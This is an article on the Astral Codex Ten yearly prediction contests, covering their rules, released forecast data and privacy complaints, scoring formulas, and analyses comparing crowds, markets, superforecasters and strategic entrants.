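# The Astral Codex Ten prediction contests: released data, outside analyses and criticisms

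## The contests, the released files and the scoring rules

The Astral Codex Ten prediction contests are yearly competitions in which readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), estimate how likely events are in the coming year. Alexander had published his own yearly predictions there and on its predecessor, Slate Star Codex, before readers joined in. An entrant gives a percentage for each yes-or-no question, such as whether Russia will invade Ukraine or whether the Dow Jones index will end the year above 35,000. After the year ends, the organisers decide the answer to each question (its "resolution") and turn the percentages into a score.

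Alexander ran the first contest, in 2022, with two graduate students: Sam Marks, a mathematician at Harvard, and Eric Neyman, who was at Columbia studying algorithms for eliciting and combining people's knowledge. After the results came in, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they had wanted to replicate earlier findings about prediction. One came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team had identified "superforecasters", people who repeatedly forecast unusually well. The contest could also test whether an average of many guesses beats most of the guessers, and whether prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat individuals. For the second contest, Alexander put the question more practically in *Who Predicted 2023?*, asking whether the most reliable guide to the future is one identifiable person, a mathematical combination of many people's forecasts (an "aggregate"),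 or something else.

The rules changed a good deal between those two years. In 2022 Marks took the questions from Alexander's own list, which included events that the journalist Matt Yglesias and Vox's Future Perfect section had already forecast. Entrants could spend at most five minutes researching each question and could not look at prediction markets. They could see Alexander's percentage for each question, and Marks used it as their answer to any question they left blank. He offered "fake internet points" instead of money.

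The 2023 contest had two stages, described in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022). In Blind Mode, which closed on 10 January, entrants again had five minutes per question and could not look at markets or at anyone else's answers. In Full Mode, open until 1 February, they could research for as long as they liked and use any source, including the Blind Mode entries, which Alexander published for that purpose. Anyone could enter both. Entrants received an average score for any question they skipped, but had to answer at least a quarter of the questions to qualify. The same 50 questions also appeared on Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities without betting, and on Manifold, a market where users bet mainly with play money.

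Metaculus has hosted the contest itself since 2024, and there is no longer a Full Mode. Entrants forecast on the site until a January deadline. Metaculus then takes a snapshot of every standing forecast and ranks entrants using only that snapshot.

| Year | Entries and questions | Host and deadline | Prizes | Scoring | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 508 entries, 71 questions | Google Form, 14 February | No money promised | Log score | Anonymized scores for each entry |
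| 2023 | 3,295 Blind Mode and 460 Full Mode entries, 50 questions | Google Form, 10 January and 1 February | At least four of $500 | A Metaculus scoring function | Blind Mode forecasts, some with survey answers; total scores |
| 2024 | 2,087 ranked entrants, 42 questions | Metaculus, 21 January | $2,500 among the top five | Sum of peer scores | Leaderboard and combined forecast |
| 2025 | 36 questions | Metaculus, 31 January | $10,000 | Metaculus tournament rules | Leaderboard and combined forecast |
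| 2026 | Questions suggested by readers | Metaculus, 17 January | $10,000 | Peer score | Leaderboard and combined forecast |

The later rows draw on several sources. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) gives that year's rules in full, but the number of entrants comes from Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, where a participant reports finishing 138th of 2,087. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) gives the deadline and the prize pool. Metaculus applies its general tournament scoring rules to any competition whose own page sets no others. The 2026 details, apart from the scoring rule, come from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. The only hint of the scoring rule is a betting question, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score*, which compares the peer scores of human entrants and bots. The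 2026 contest was still running in early December 2026.

### What the organisers released

The early contests are unusual because outsiders can check the organisers' comparisons against the underlying entries. The files differ from year to year, and each has gaps.

The 2022 scores are in a public spreadsheet with one row per question and one column per entrant. It also has columns for Alexander, the prediction markets, the average superforecaster and some combined forecasts. Rows below the scores show each entrant's total, percentile and answers to questions about profession, degree, superforecaster status, and whether they identify with the rationalist forum LessWrong or with effective altruism. The best total on the questions that had a market price is 25.68, which matches the winner's score published by Astral Codex Ten, so this is the official score file.

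Blank answers were scored as if the entrant had given Alexander's own forecast, which limits how the sheet can be used. Alexander gave a 30% chance that Manifold would still be active at the end of 2022, and many entrants have exactly his score on that question. Some may have agreed with him and others presumably left it blank, but the sheet does not distinguish between them. An average over these entries therefore includes an unknown number of copies of Alexander's forecast, mostly on the obscure questions.

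The 2023 file is larger and cleaner. When Full Mode opened, Alexander released all 3,295 Blind Mode entries on Astral Codex Ten. The file gives the actual percentages, as whole numbers from 1 to 99, and leaves skipped questions blank. For entrants who had given permission, he also attached their answers from his separate survey of ACX readers. He suggested giving PhDs double weight, or testing whether accuracy correlates with vivid dreams. According to one reader's count in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, 51% of entrants answered all 50 questions.

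The main gap in the released data is Full Mode. Jordan Breffle, a reader who built an app for exploring the data, said in the same comments that, as far as he knew, Alexander had not released the Full Mode entries. Outsiders can therefore rerun the comparisons for people who had five minutes per question, but must rely on the organisers' reported results for those who had weeks. Breffle's page, *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024), describes the Brier score (defined below) as the basis for the prizes, but Neyman used a Metaculus function. Breffle acknowledged the difference in the comments, and anyone who takes rankings from the app should check which score they are based on.

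Individual forecasts seem to be unavailable for the contests from 2024 onward. Metaculus publishes a leaderboard and its users' combined forecast, which is hidden at first. Neither its contest pages for 2024 and 2025 nor Alexander's 2026 announcement mentions a download of individual entries like the 2023 file.

### Privacy complaints

The survey answers made the 2023 file useful to analysts but worried some of the people in it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten warned that it was "very easy to personally identify people" from, for example, a local meetup group outside California, and that many of the survey questions were very personal. Another had thought that only Alexander would use the link between survey answers and forecasts, for his own analysis. The file seems to have included each American's state at first. A reader who downloaded it later found only countries, and the reader who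 had complained concluded that Alexander had removed the states after posting it. Several entrants said they had found their own rows from their personal details, which suggests that an acquaintance could do the same.

A second problem arose in 2024, when Alexander wanted to tell people their scores. On the entry form, anyone who preferred not to give an email address on the survey could make up a password, so that he could still match the two sets of answers. He published the scores beside these "ID keys" in plain text. Many people had used their email address as the key, as readers pointed out on Astral Codex Ten, and one had added a note asking him not to share the rest. Others had no key because it was optional. Alexander replied that the person who had built a private lookup tool the year before had no time to do it again, and that he had no other good method.

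The LessWrong post *Making 2023 ACX Prediction Results Public* proposed a replacement, which was to list each score beside a shortened hash of the entrant's email address. A hash is a code that anyone can compute from the address but that can't simply be turned back into it. One commenter thought this was fine, since the old lookup tool had also let anyone who knew an entrant's address see their score. Another thought it would stop casual snooping but not a determined attacker. After an attempt to email everyone failed, Alexander adopted the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 322*. Eight people shared a code with someone else, and he posted a corrected list, with total scores only, in *Open Thread 323*. The scores ranged from −2.185 to 0.275.

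### How the scores work

Marks explained to entrants why calibration alone is too weak a test of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions they made with 70% confidence came true. Someone who picks a team at random before every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance will end the season almost perfectly calibrated, without having given any information about which teams would win. A scoring rule rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated.

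Write p for the probability an entrant gave to the event. The 2022 contest used the log score, where lower is better:

- if the event happens, the score is −ln p
- if it does not, the score is −ln(1 − p)

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Again lower is better:

- Brier score = (p − o)²

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the log score is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and the Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it does not happen, the log score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64. The two rules diverge near certainty. Compared with a wrong forecast of 80%, a wrong forecast of 99% raises the Brier score by about half, from 0.64 to 0.98, but nearly triples the log score, from 1.61 to 4.61. A wrong forecast of 100% has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score, which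 is a good reason to accept only numbers from 1 to 99.

Because the 2022 sheet gives every outcome as well as the scores, a reader can invert the log formula to recover almost all the original percentages, to within rounding. For example, a score of 0.51 on an event that did not happen means that 1 − p = e^(−0.51), so the entrant had given the event a 40% chance.

Metaculus's peer score starts from the log score and compares it with everyone else's on the same question. If q is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities that the n other forecasters gave to it, then:

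- peer score = 100 × [ln q − (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)/n]

A higher peer score is better, and zero is average. Suppose one person says 80% and all the others say 60%. If the event happens, the first forecaster earns 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. In the 2024 contest, Metaculus added up each person's peer scores on the questions they had answered, so skipping a question counted the same as getting an average score on it.

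The scoring formula for 2023 is less certain. The announcement had said only that it would "probably" be Brier, as one entrant remarked on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander named "the Metaculus scoring function" in his results post, but Metaculus has several. An ambiguity in how to apply it later produced a second set of winners, which he listed in *Open Thread 320*.

Both the log score and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes the probability is b but reports p expects a score of

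b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = b. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, by contrast, rewards exaggeration. A person who believes 80% expects a distance of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 if they report 80%, but only 0.2 if they report 100%.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but a contest that rewards only the top places can give them motives other than maximizing that score. Metaculus noted in its 2024 rules that splitting the prize money among the top five differed from its usual method, which aligns with proper scoring rules.

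### Two totals that do not add up

The official numbers contain two discrepancies, the first of which concerns 2022. Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that an entrant who answered 50% throughout would have scored 40.21. Each such answer adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score, so the figure implies 58 questions (58 ln 2 = 40.20). But he said in a footnote that the published scores covered the 61 of 71 questions for which he had market estimates, which would give a score of 42.28 (61 ln 2).

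The score sheet clears up most of this. It lists 70 questions, three of which have no outcome or scores: whether the Biden administration would set the social cost of carbon at $100 a ton or more, whether Nancy Pelosi would announce her retirement, and a repeat of a question about Emmanuel Macron's re-election. Nine of the other 67 have no market score, and the winner's published 25.68 is the total over the remaining 58. Alexander may have counted the three dropped questions to get the footnote's 61, though he did not say so. It is also unclear why he gave 71 questions when the sheet has 70. Marks had launched the contest with 74.

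Alexander offered no explanation for the second discrepancy. The 2023 results on Astral Codex Ten refer to "4,215 Blind Mode and Full Mode participants", but the 3,295 Blind Mode entries and 460 Full Mode entries total 3,755. The difference is 460, so Full Mode may have been added twice. The smaller total fits better with the roughly 3,700 emails that one reader was preparing to send when he volunteered to distribute the scores. The choice of total makes very little difference to percentile ranks. An entrant whom only four people beat is in the top 0.09% of 4,215 or the top 0.11% of 3,755.

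## How crowds, markets and superforecasters compared

Alexander judged each forecasting method by the percentile it would have reached if it had been an entrant. A method at the 95th percentile beat 95% of the people in the contest. He published these comparisons for 2022 and 2023:

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Mean of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
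| Neyman's adjusted aggregate | 85th | Not reported |
| Mean of the superforecasters | 97th | Between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th (mixed sources) | 89th (Manifold) |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | Did not take part | 98th |
| Metaculus | Not compared | 99.5th |

Twelve superforecasters entered in 2022 and 56 in 2023. In both years, the average of their forecasts did better than the average of all entrants' forecasts, even though it drew on far fewer people. The markets ranked first in 2022 but did worse than the simple average of all entrants' forecasts in 2023.

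Part of the crowd's success is guaranteed by arithmetic. Write pᵢ for each person's forecast, p̄ for their mean and o for the outcome. Then, for the Brier score:

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The error of the mean forecast equals the average person's error minus the spread of the forecasts, so the mean forecast beats the average score whenever people disagree. A similar guarantee holds for the log score. On the 58 questions with a market price in 2022, the average entrant scored 35.71 and the mean forecast scored 31.95 (lower is better). The algebra doesn't guarantee that the mean will beat 84% or 95% of individuals, so we can learn something about the entrants from those results.

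Averaging can't remove an error that most people share. The 2023 contest asked whether Russia would take Zaporizhzhia and whether Ukraine would take Luhansk or Sevastopol. None of the three cities changed hands, but one reader calculated that the entrants' answers implied, on average, at least an 80% chance that one side would capture a city from the other, assuming that the two sides wouldn't both do so.

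### Unequal conditions

In 2022 entrants had five minutes per question, while people betting on the markets could take as long as they liked. Alexander called the comparison unfair for that reason. Marks also told entrants they could take into account the forecasts of Alexander, Yglesias and Vox (Marks 2022).

That advice, and the use of Alexander's numbers to fill blank answers, probably pulled the crowd's forecasts towards his, which were sometimes badly wrong. He gave a 90% chance that inflation for the year would be below 5%, but it was above 5%. Converting the log scores for this question back into percentages gives 68% for the mean entrant, 73% for the mean superforecaster and 45% for the market.

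Marks also constructed part of the 2022 "market" himself. For the question of whether unemployment would be below 5% in December, he had a price on the betting site Kalshi that implied a 92% chance the rate would never go above 6%. He converted this to 80% by a method he called "silly and ad hoc", then combined it with Manifold's 49% to get 73%. He found no market on whether the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates more than three times. A commenter estimated about 84% from interest-rate futures prices, and the score in the released sheet matches that number.

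Marks and Neyman thought the markets had been at a disadvantage too. Most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten participants, only months after the site started. They suspected the markets did well because only people who knew something about a question bet on it, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything. On that view, larger markets might do even better in 2023.

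The 2023 markets were larger, with between 80 and 1,500 participants each and an average of about 150, but the conditions were still unequal. Alexander pooled the Blind Mode and Full Mode entrants because their median scores were almost the same, and gave Manifold and Metaculus a score somewhere between their January and February results. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he was "unprincipledly lumping them together". The two sites had more research time than the Blind Mode entrants and up to three weeks more news. These advantages make Manifold's 89th percentile more surprising and make Metaculus's 99.5th look somewhat better than it should.

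Samotsvety's result has different problems. One member made the forecasts and ran them by the rest of the team, who raised no objections, so it was hardly a test of group forecasting. The team could not formally enter for legal reasons and sent its forecasts later, so Alexander had to trust that they dated from January.

### Did the market "subtract value"?

Alexander found Manifold's score surprisingly bad for a method that combines many people's views. He said Manifold did worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants, about the number of people in a typical market. "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value!" he wrote, and added that someone might want to double-check.

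One reader compared the Manifold prices at the Blind Mode cutoff with the mean and the median of the Blind Mode entries. The median came first, Manifold was a close second and the mean was last. He got the same order using the log score. This contradicts the published ranking, in which the mean was well ahead of Manifold. His Manifold prices were from an earlier date, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference, since earlier prices should have been less accurate, if anything. The scoring function may have mattered, but nobody seems to have reconciled the two results.

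The median's advantage over the mean is easier to understand. Suppose nine people give an event a 5% chance and one gives it 95%. The mean is 14% and the median is 5%. If the dissenter is careless, the median is the better forecast.

The reader calculated that the median forecasts gave the whole set of outcomes a higher probability than Manifold's prices did, but less than twice as high (a likelihood ratio of less than two to one). That is a log-score difference of less than ln 2, or 0.69 points, over all 50 questions. His calculation gives some support to Alexander's claim about the median, but one question could reverse the result.

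Another reader suggested that the question might have been number 14, on China's reported COVID cases. At one point a single user with a lot of play money owned most of the Yes shares and had pushed the price to about 90%. The event didn't happen. On the log score, a wrong forecast of 90% loses 2.30 points and one of 80% loses 1.61. If the price was still near 90% when the scores were taken, lowering it to 80% would have erased the median's entire lead.

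He argued more broadly that a market weights people by how much they bet, which depends on their wealth and appetite for risk as well as their knowledge. Poor forecasters are often overconfident, so giving confidence extra weight may do harm. Other traders can profit by correcting a bad price, but enough of them have to notice it and have the money to move it. The 2022 result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because markets with fewer than ten participants must often have been just as concentrated, yet they scored far better.

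Some evidence suggests that traders could beat Manifold's 2023 prices. The blogger and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024) that he had made money on 30 of the 2023 markets and lost on 12. He had paid an average price of about 58%, so if the prices were right he should have expected to win about 24. If the bets were also independent, he would win 30 or more by luck roughly one time in twenty. Mowshowitz noted that he might have benefited from a year in which little happened outside AI. *2023 prediction evaluations* describes one of his bets, from February 2023, on Vladimir Putin keeping power. He thought Manifold's price was too low and Metaculus's 90% was more accurate, so he bought Yes shares, and Putin stayed in office.

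A defence of Manifold appears in a betting question on the site. The person who posted it called the 2023 result "striking" and thought there were structural reasons for it, but argued against taking it at face value, mainly because Manifold had been much smaller at the start of 2023 and had since become more accurate through growth and other improvements. This argument is also hard to reconcile with 2022, when most of the winning market prices came from an even smaller Manifold.

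Traders gave Manifold an 18% chance of beating Metaculus in the 2024 contest. The question was to be settled by Alexander's analysis or the best available substitute. No result of the 2024 comparison seems to have been published.

Evidence from outside the contest also favours Metaculus. A Metaculus employee compared the two sites on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 questions. But the bot's operator had picked the questions to suit his own interests, many of them were about Ukraine, and Metaculus had far more forecasters on them. The comparison can't separate the effect of betting from that of a bigger or more committed crowd.

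### Breffle's analysis and the three cities

Breffle's app for exploring the Blind Mode data shows how forecasts varied with experience, simulates different outcomes, and tests which survey answers were associated with a good Brier score. He also released the code. He had used the same Blind Mode data to enter Full Mode, with what *ACX 2023 prediction contest* calls a "simple prediction aggregation method".

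Using the app, one reader noticed that forecasts on many of the COVID questions had two peaks, even among superforecasters. The mean hides this split because it falls between the peaks, at a number few forecasters believe.

It also had a serious error at first. When readers asked for individual scores, Breffle added a table in which the forecasts on the first question ran from high to low, as the ranks did. A reader pointed out that he had probably sorted that column separately from the rest, so the answers no longer matched the people beside them. The top row was also full of 1s and 99s, which would have been odd for the best forecaster. Breffle confirmed the mistake and corrected the table.

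The corrected table conflicted with Alexander's own analysis. Alexander had published the correlation between people's score on each question and their overall score. It was negative for Sevastopol, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia, meaning that better forecasters did worse on all three. A reader who had tried to explain this result later checked it against Breffle's table and found the opposite. People with better Brier scores had given lower chances of each city changing hands, which was closer to the truth.

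The reader suggested that one of the tables might still contain an error, or that Alexander's table might cover Full Mode. He doubted that the choice of scoring rule was responsible, because the pattern in Breffle's data was so clear. Outsiders can't test the second suggestion because the Full Mode entries haven't been released.

### The aggreCAT test

Readers could also use the 2023 file to try more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. David Reinstein, an economist, asked other readers how to use a model that predicts each person's accuracy from their background and answers. Superforecasters tend to be more accurate, for instance, but that alone doesn't determine whether to count each of them twice or twenty times.

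Reinstein tried out aggreCAT, a software package for combining expert judgements, in a set of working notes, Rethink Priorities' *Other suggested sections*. The package was a poor fit for the contest data. Several of its methods are designed for experts who give a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound, then revise them after discussion, but ACX entrants gave a single number for each question and did not revise it. The package also did not accept missing values, so Reinstein filled each blank with the average answer to that question.

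The package's geometric mean (the nth root of n numbers multiplied together) then failed on the question about Putin. It returned 99 when Reinstein gave it 154 forecasts and infinity when he gave it 155. The product probably became too large for the computer to store. Standard double-precision arithmetic stops at about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and multiplying 99 by itself gives about 2 × 10³⁰⁷ with 154 factors and 2 × 10³⁰⁹ with 155. Reinstein wrote a replacement that avoids the problem by averaging the logarithms.

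He made up the weights because he was short of time. He multiplied the weight of superforecasters by 20 and divided that of people with no forecasting experience by five. He raised the weight of people with PhDs or high maths scores, and lowered it for those who gave extreme answers about Putin or often answered 50%. He also meant to replace every 50% answer with the question's average, but his code searched for 0.5 in a file of whole numbers, so this step would have changed nothing.

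His final forecast gave 40% weight to Metaculus, 20% to his own predictions, and 20% each to a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean, and he then made some adjustments by hand. The notes contain no accuracy score for the blend or any of its parts. They document some practical obstacles but don't show whether aggreCAT's methods would have beaten a plain average.

### Traits of good forecasters

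If some kinds of people forecast better, an aggregate could give them more weight. The organisers looked for such groups in 2022 and found little. In the raw scores, liberals did better than conservatives and older people did better than younger ones. Neyman argued that a few very bad scores were distorting these comparisons and that percentile ranks were a better measure. Both differences disappeared when the organisers used ranks.

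In the released sheet, one entrant scored 72.14 on the 58 questions with market prices, about six standard deviations worse than the average of 35.71. In a group of 50 otherwise average people, this entrant would worsen the mean score by 0.73 points. Comparing ranks would limit this distortion, because the entrant would only count as last or close to it.

LessWrong users did not do significantly better than others. People who reported an IQ above 150 scored almost as well as the superforecasters. IQ correlated fairly well with accuracy in raw scores, but in percentile ranks the effect appeared only when Alexander compared people above and below 150. He warned that the result was sensitive to the cutoff, that the sample was small and that self-reported IQs are unreliable.

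The 2023 survey data allowed a much wider search for answers that correlated with forecasting score. A reader who went through the results in Breffle's app reported that the strongest correlation was below 0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in scores.

Readers misinterpreted these weak results at first because Breffle had used the Brier score, where lower is better, so a positive correlation meant worse forecasts. The largest positive correlation was with approval of Donald Trump, and one reader asked what conservatives were getting right. Another suggested that a conservative who reads a mostly left-leaning blog is used to seeking out other views. A third noticed positive correlations with alcoholism, LSD use and post-traumatic stress disorder, and negative ones with SAT scores and forecasting experience. After Breffle explained the scoring, one disappointed reader concluded,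 "So it's the standard 'liberals and smart and healthy people do better'".

The political result is in the same direction as the raw 2022 scores. It may still reflect which questions the contest asked, and with so many survey answers to test, some correlations would appear by chance.

### How few questions decide the order

Metaculus hoped that the 2023 questions would provide a "common standard" for comparing forecasters and sites, according to its page for the *ACX 2023 prediction contest*. The markets' fall from the 99.5th percentile to the 89th suggests that 50 or 60 questions are too few for this. The two percentiles are based on different markets, entrants and scoring rules. But even with these held fixed, a small change in score can move a method far up or down the ranking.

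In the 2022 sheet, an entrant with a log score of 31.31 on the 58 questions was at the 89th percentile and one with 30.40 was at the 95th. That gap of 0.91 points is about the difference between giving 90% and giving 75% to a single answer that turns out to be wrong. If scores were as close together in 2023, one bad price could account for the whole published gap between Manifold and the mean entrant.

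The markets' 2022 lead also depended on a few questions. Their total was 26.59, which put them 3.12 points ahead of the mean superforecaster's 29.71. They gained 1.90 points on three questions: inflation, whether the Dow would end above 35,000, and whether Google would widely allow remote work. They lost 2.55 points on three others, about the price of ether relative to bitcoin, a new COVID variant, and SpaceX's Starship reaching orbit.

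On a sample of 36 of the questions, the gap between the two forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.36 points per question. If all 58 questions were independent, the total gap would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (0.36 × √58), nearly as large as the lead. The uncertainty is probably greater because the questions were related. For example, high inflation affected the answers about prices, interest rates and the stock market.

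When the 2022 entries came out, Neyman warned that he expected luck to play a large part in which aggregation methods did well, because most of them give similar numbers and there were few questions. He said a better method had "a pretty decent chance" of finishing behind a worse one. If the markets' average advantage over the superforecasters in 2022 was real, it would take about 180 independent questions for their lead to reach twice the variation expected from chance.

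## What a high rank means

Luck also moves individual entrants up and down the table, and in the early contests only the top places won anything. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but someone who only wants to win doesn't care about their expected score. For them 50th place is no better than last, so they gain from making their score more variable, even if it gets somewhat worse on average. An Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by Nuño Sempere describes this as a general problem with tournaments that reward the top few forecasters, and one that gets worse with fewer questions.

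Suppose a contest asks about 50 flips of a fair coin, and the lowest total Brier score wins. An entrant who gives the true probability, 50%, every time scores 0.25 per flip, or 12.5 in total. Another entrant picks 12 of the flips, answers 99% or 1% at random on each, and answers 50% on the rest. Each right guess scores almost 0 and each wrong one scores 0.98, so this entrant's total averages about 15.4. But the second entrant has a 7.3% chance (299/4096) of getting at least 9 of the 12 right, which is enough to beat 12.5. If 3,000 people do this independently, about 220 of them will beat 12.5, and there is a 52% chance that at least one will get all 12 right and score 9.5.

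The number 12 comes from a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten. He worked out that if everyone plays to win, the right number of gambles is close to log₂ of the number of players, which is 11.6 for 3,000 players. Each gamble halves the number of players with a perfect record, so after that many gambles about one is left. Someone who makes fewer gambles will probably lose to that player.

Gambling on every flip is a mistake, however. An entrant who answers 99% or 1% on all 50 flips averages a score of 24.5 and needs at least 38 right guesses to beat the honest answer. The chance of getting that many is about 1 in 6,500. The log score penalizes errors more heavily, so the reader thought using it would lower the best number of gambles by about one.

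He was less sure how far this applied to the real contest. Honest entrants already disagreed so much that a little extra variance might not help anyone. If a good forecaster can see that an event everyone else puts at 70% has a 2% chance, people who merely exaggerate will rarely catch up.

### Entrants who played to win

Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won the 2022 contest. He told Astral Codex Ten that he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each one. As a rule of thumb, he divided the probability that a set of forecasts would be accurate by the number of competitors likely to submit a similar set. He therefore looked for outcomes that others were underrating.

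He thought they were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also upset the consensus on inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrencies. So he gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given each one in isolation. He compared this to leverage, and said that if Russia had not invaded, he would probably have done much worse than the average entrant.

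Connected questions make this kind of bet more attractive. Suppose you think there's a 30% chance of an invasion, and that each of five other events has an 80% chance if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each event then has a 38% chance overall. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.8%. Because they all depend on the invasion, it is 9.9%. Each question is scored separately, so the connection doesn't change anyone's expected total, but it makes an extreme total much more likely. Before Kupyn's account appeared, a reader suggested in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that exploiting correlated questions would work better than just raising one's confidence.

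Zach Stein-Perlman, a research analyst at AI Impacts who came 8th, used the simpler method. He left a note on his 2022 entry saying that he was deliberately overconfident and that the organisers might want to exclude him from their analysis. He called a claim on the entry form, that there was no strategic advantage in answering dishonestly, "totally false". He was trying to maximize his chance of getting the "eternal glory" that Alexander had promised the winner. He said he would have answered honestly if Alexander had asked him to.

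Two such entrants in the top eight don't prove that gambling is a good strategy, because we don't know how many others tried it and did badly. In 2022, 11% of entrants scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Some of them may have gambled and lost, but we can't tell from the score sheet which entrants gambled and which were sincerely overconfident.

Entrants in 2023 discussed the problem openly. One planned to bet on nothing much changing, with "some unreasonably high probability". Another had considered answering 99% to everything. A third, who said he had ignored these incentives, added that anyone who wanted the money should bet against events such as nuclear war, since Alexander would be unlikely to pay out afterwards. The released forecasts are therefore not all sincere beliefs, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to study calibration.

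### Skipping questions

In 2023, an entrant who skipped a question got the average score on it. Before the contest, a reader warned that a few terrible forecasts could lower that average so much that answering 50% would be safer than skipping.

Suppose nine people give an event a 60% chance, one gives it 1%, and it happens. On the log score, the average is the same as for a forecast of 40%:

(9 ln 0.6 + ln 0.01)/10 = −0.92 = ln 0.40

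Someone who answers 50% gets a log score of −0.69, which is better than skipping if the event happens. (Higher is better here because the score omits the minus sign used in 2022.) If the event doesn't happen, the average score is the same as for giving that outcome a 44% chance, so answering 50% beats skipping either way. Under the Brier score, skipping would be slightly better if the event happened (0.242 against 0.25) and clearly worse if it didn't (0.324 against 0.25). Entrants did not know for certain which rule Alexander would use.

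The warning proved correct for the contest as a whole. In his results post, Alexander reported that answering 50% throughout would have scored very slightly better than getting the mean score on every question. He also suggested that the average participant did worse than 50%, but corrected this in *Open Thread 319*. The median entrant had beaten 50% throughout, and only the mean was worse, as we'd expect if a minority had made very bad forecasts.

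Another reader had the opposite worry, that people would skip the questions they knew least about and get a better score than they would have earned by answering. He proposed scoring skipped questions at about the 40th percentile instead of the average. The 2023 results give his worry some support. Adam, a software product manager, ranked highest among entrants who answered all 50 questions. He came 8th in Blind Mode, so all seven people above him had skipped at least one. About half of all entrants skipped something, so if skipping had nothing to do with rank, the chance that all of the top seven would be skippers is less than 1%.

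In 2022, a blank answer counted instead as Alexander's own forecast. One of the two people listed in 3rd place, who went by PPV, said he had skipped every question on which he would "clearly be average or worse", and that there were a lot of them. His rank therefore depended partly on Alexander's forecasts, which finished at the 54th percentile.

Metaculus's peer score has the same feature as the 2023 rule. The Metaculus *Scores FAQ* reports that the median peer score on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions is +2, compared with zero for a skipped question, so a typical forecaster does slightly better by answering.

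### How rulings changed the winners

After Alexander emailed the 2022 prizewinners, an entrant pointed out mistakes in the resolutions. The organisers had ruled that no Cabinet-level official in the Biden administration had resigned, but Eric Lander, a science adviser with Cabinet rank, had. They also changed two rulings that had followed the question-writers' own marking, because Nancy Pelosi had announced that she would retire as Democratic leader, not from Congress, and the administration had announced only possible plans to raise its estimate of the social cost of carbon.

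The corrections changed 3rd, 4th and 5th place but not 1st or 2nd. Alexander recognised everyone who placed in the top five under either set of rulings, so seven people shared the five places. Most other changes were small, but some entrants who were very confident on the corrected questions moved a few dozen places. Reversing one ruling changes the log score of a 95% forecast by 2.94 points, about three times the gap between the 89th and 95th percentiles that year.

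The scoring criteria for the 2023 contest were ambiguous. Alexander and his helpers discovered this while preparing to email people their scores, and found that a second reading of the criteria produced different winners. Alexander did not say what the ambiguity was. He listed five new winners on Astral Codex Ten, including Datscilly, who had topped a Metaculus accuracy ranking for 2018 to 2021, and Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge. In Blind Mode, Adam rose from 8th to 1st. In Full Mode, Douglas Campbell had placed 1st under the first reading, with the highest score in the whole contest. Under the second, Ezra Karger took 1st place and Peter Wildeford rose from 12th to 2nd.

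One reader had asked how the rankings would change under different scoring methods, such as filling in blanks with 50% and averaging the log scores. He expected the overall order to stay much the same, with some changes near the top. The second list of winners suggests that the changes near the top can be large.

### Luck and skill

In 2023, Alexander looked at the five of the top 15 entrants from 2022 who had entered again. On average they reached the 88th percentile, or about 395th place. If high ranks were pure luck, they would have finished near the average. He concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their rank to luck.

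Five people is a small sample, but the result would be surprising if skill played no part. The chance that five random percentiles would average 88 or more is about 1 in 1,500. Alexander labels the figure "Median 2022 winner", and if it is a median rather than a mean, the chance rises to about 1 in 70. The five also chose to come back, so they may have been more serious about forecasting than the ten who didn't.

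Alexander's results show how much one person's rank can vary. He rose from the 54th percentile in 2022 to the 88th in Blind Mode in 2023. The rules may explain part of the improvement, since in 2022 everyone else could see his forecasts before making their own.

Some of the strongest evidence of repeatable skill comes from Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. He came 7th in 2022, and in 2023 only four entrants in either mode beat him under the first scoring method. If ranks were random and the whole 2022 top seven had returned, there would be roughly a 1% chance of at least one of them finishing in the top five of about 3,755 entrants.

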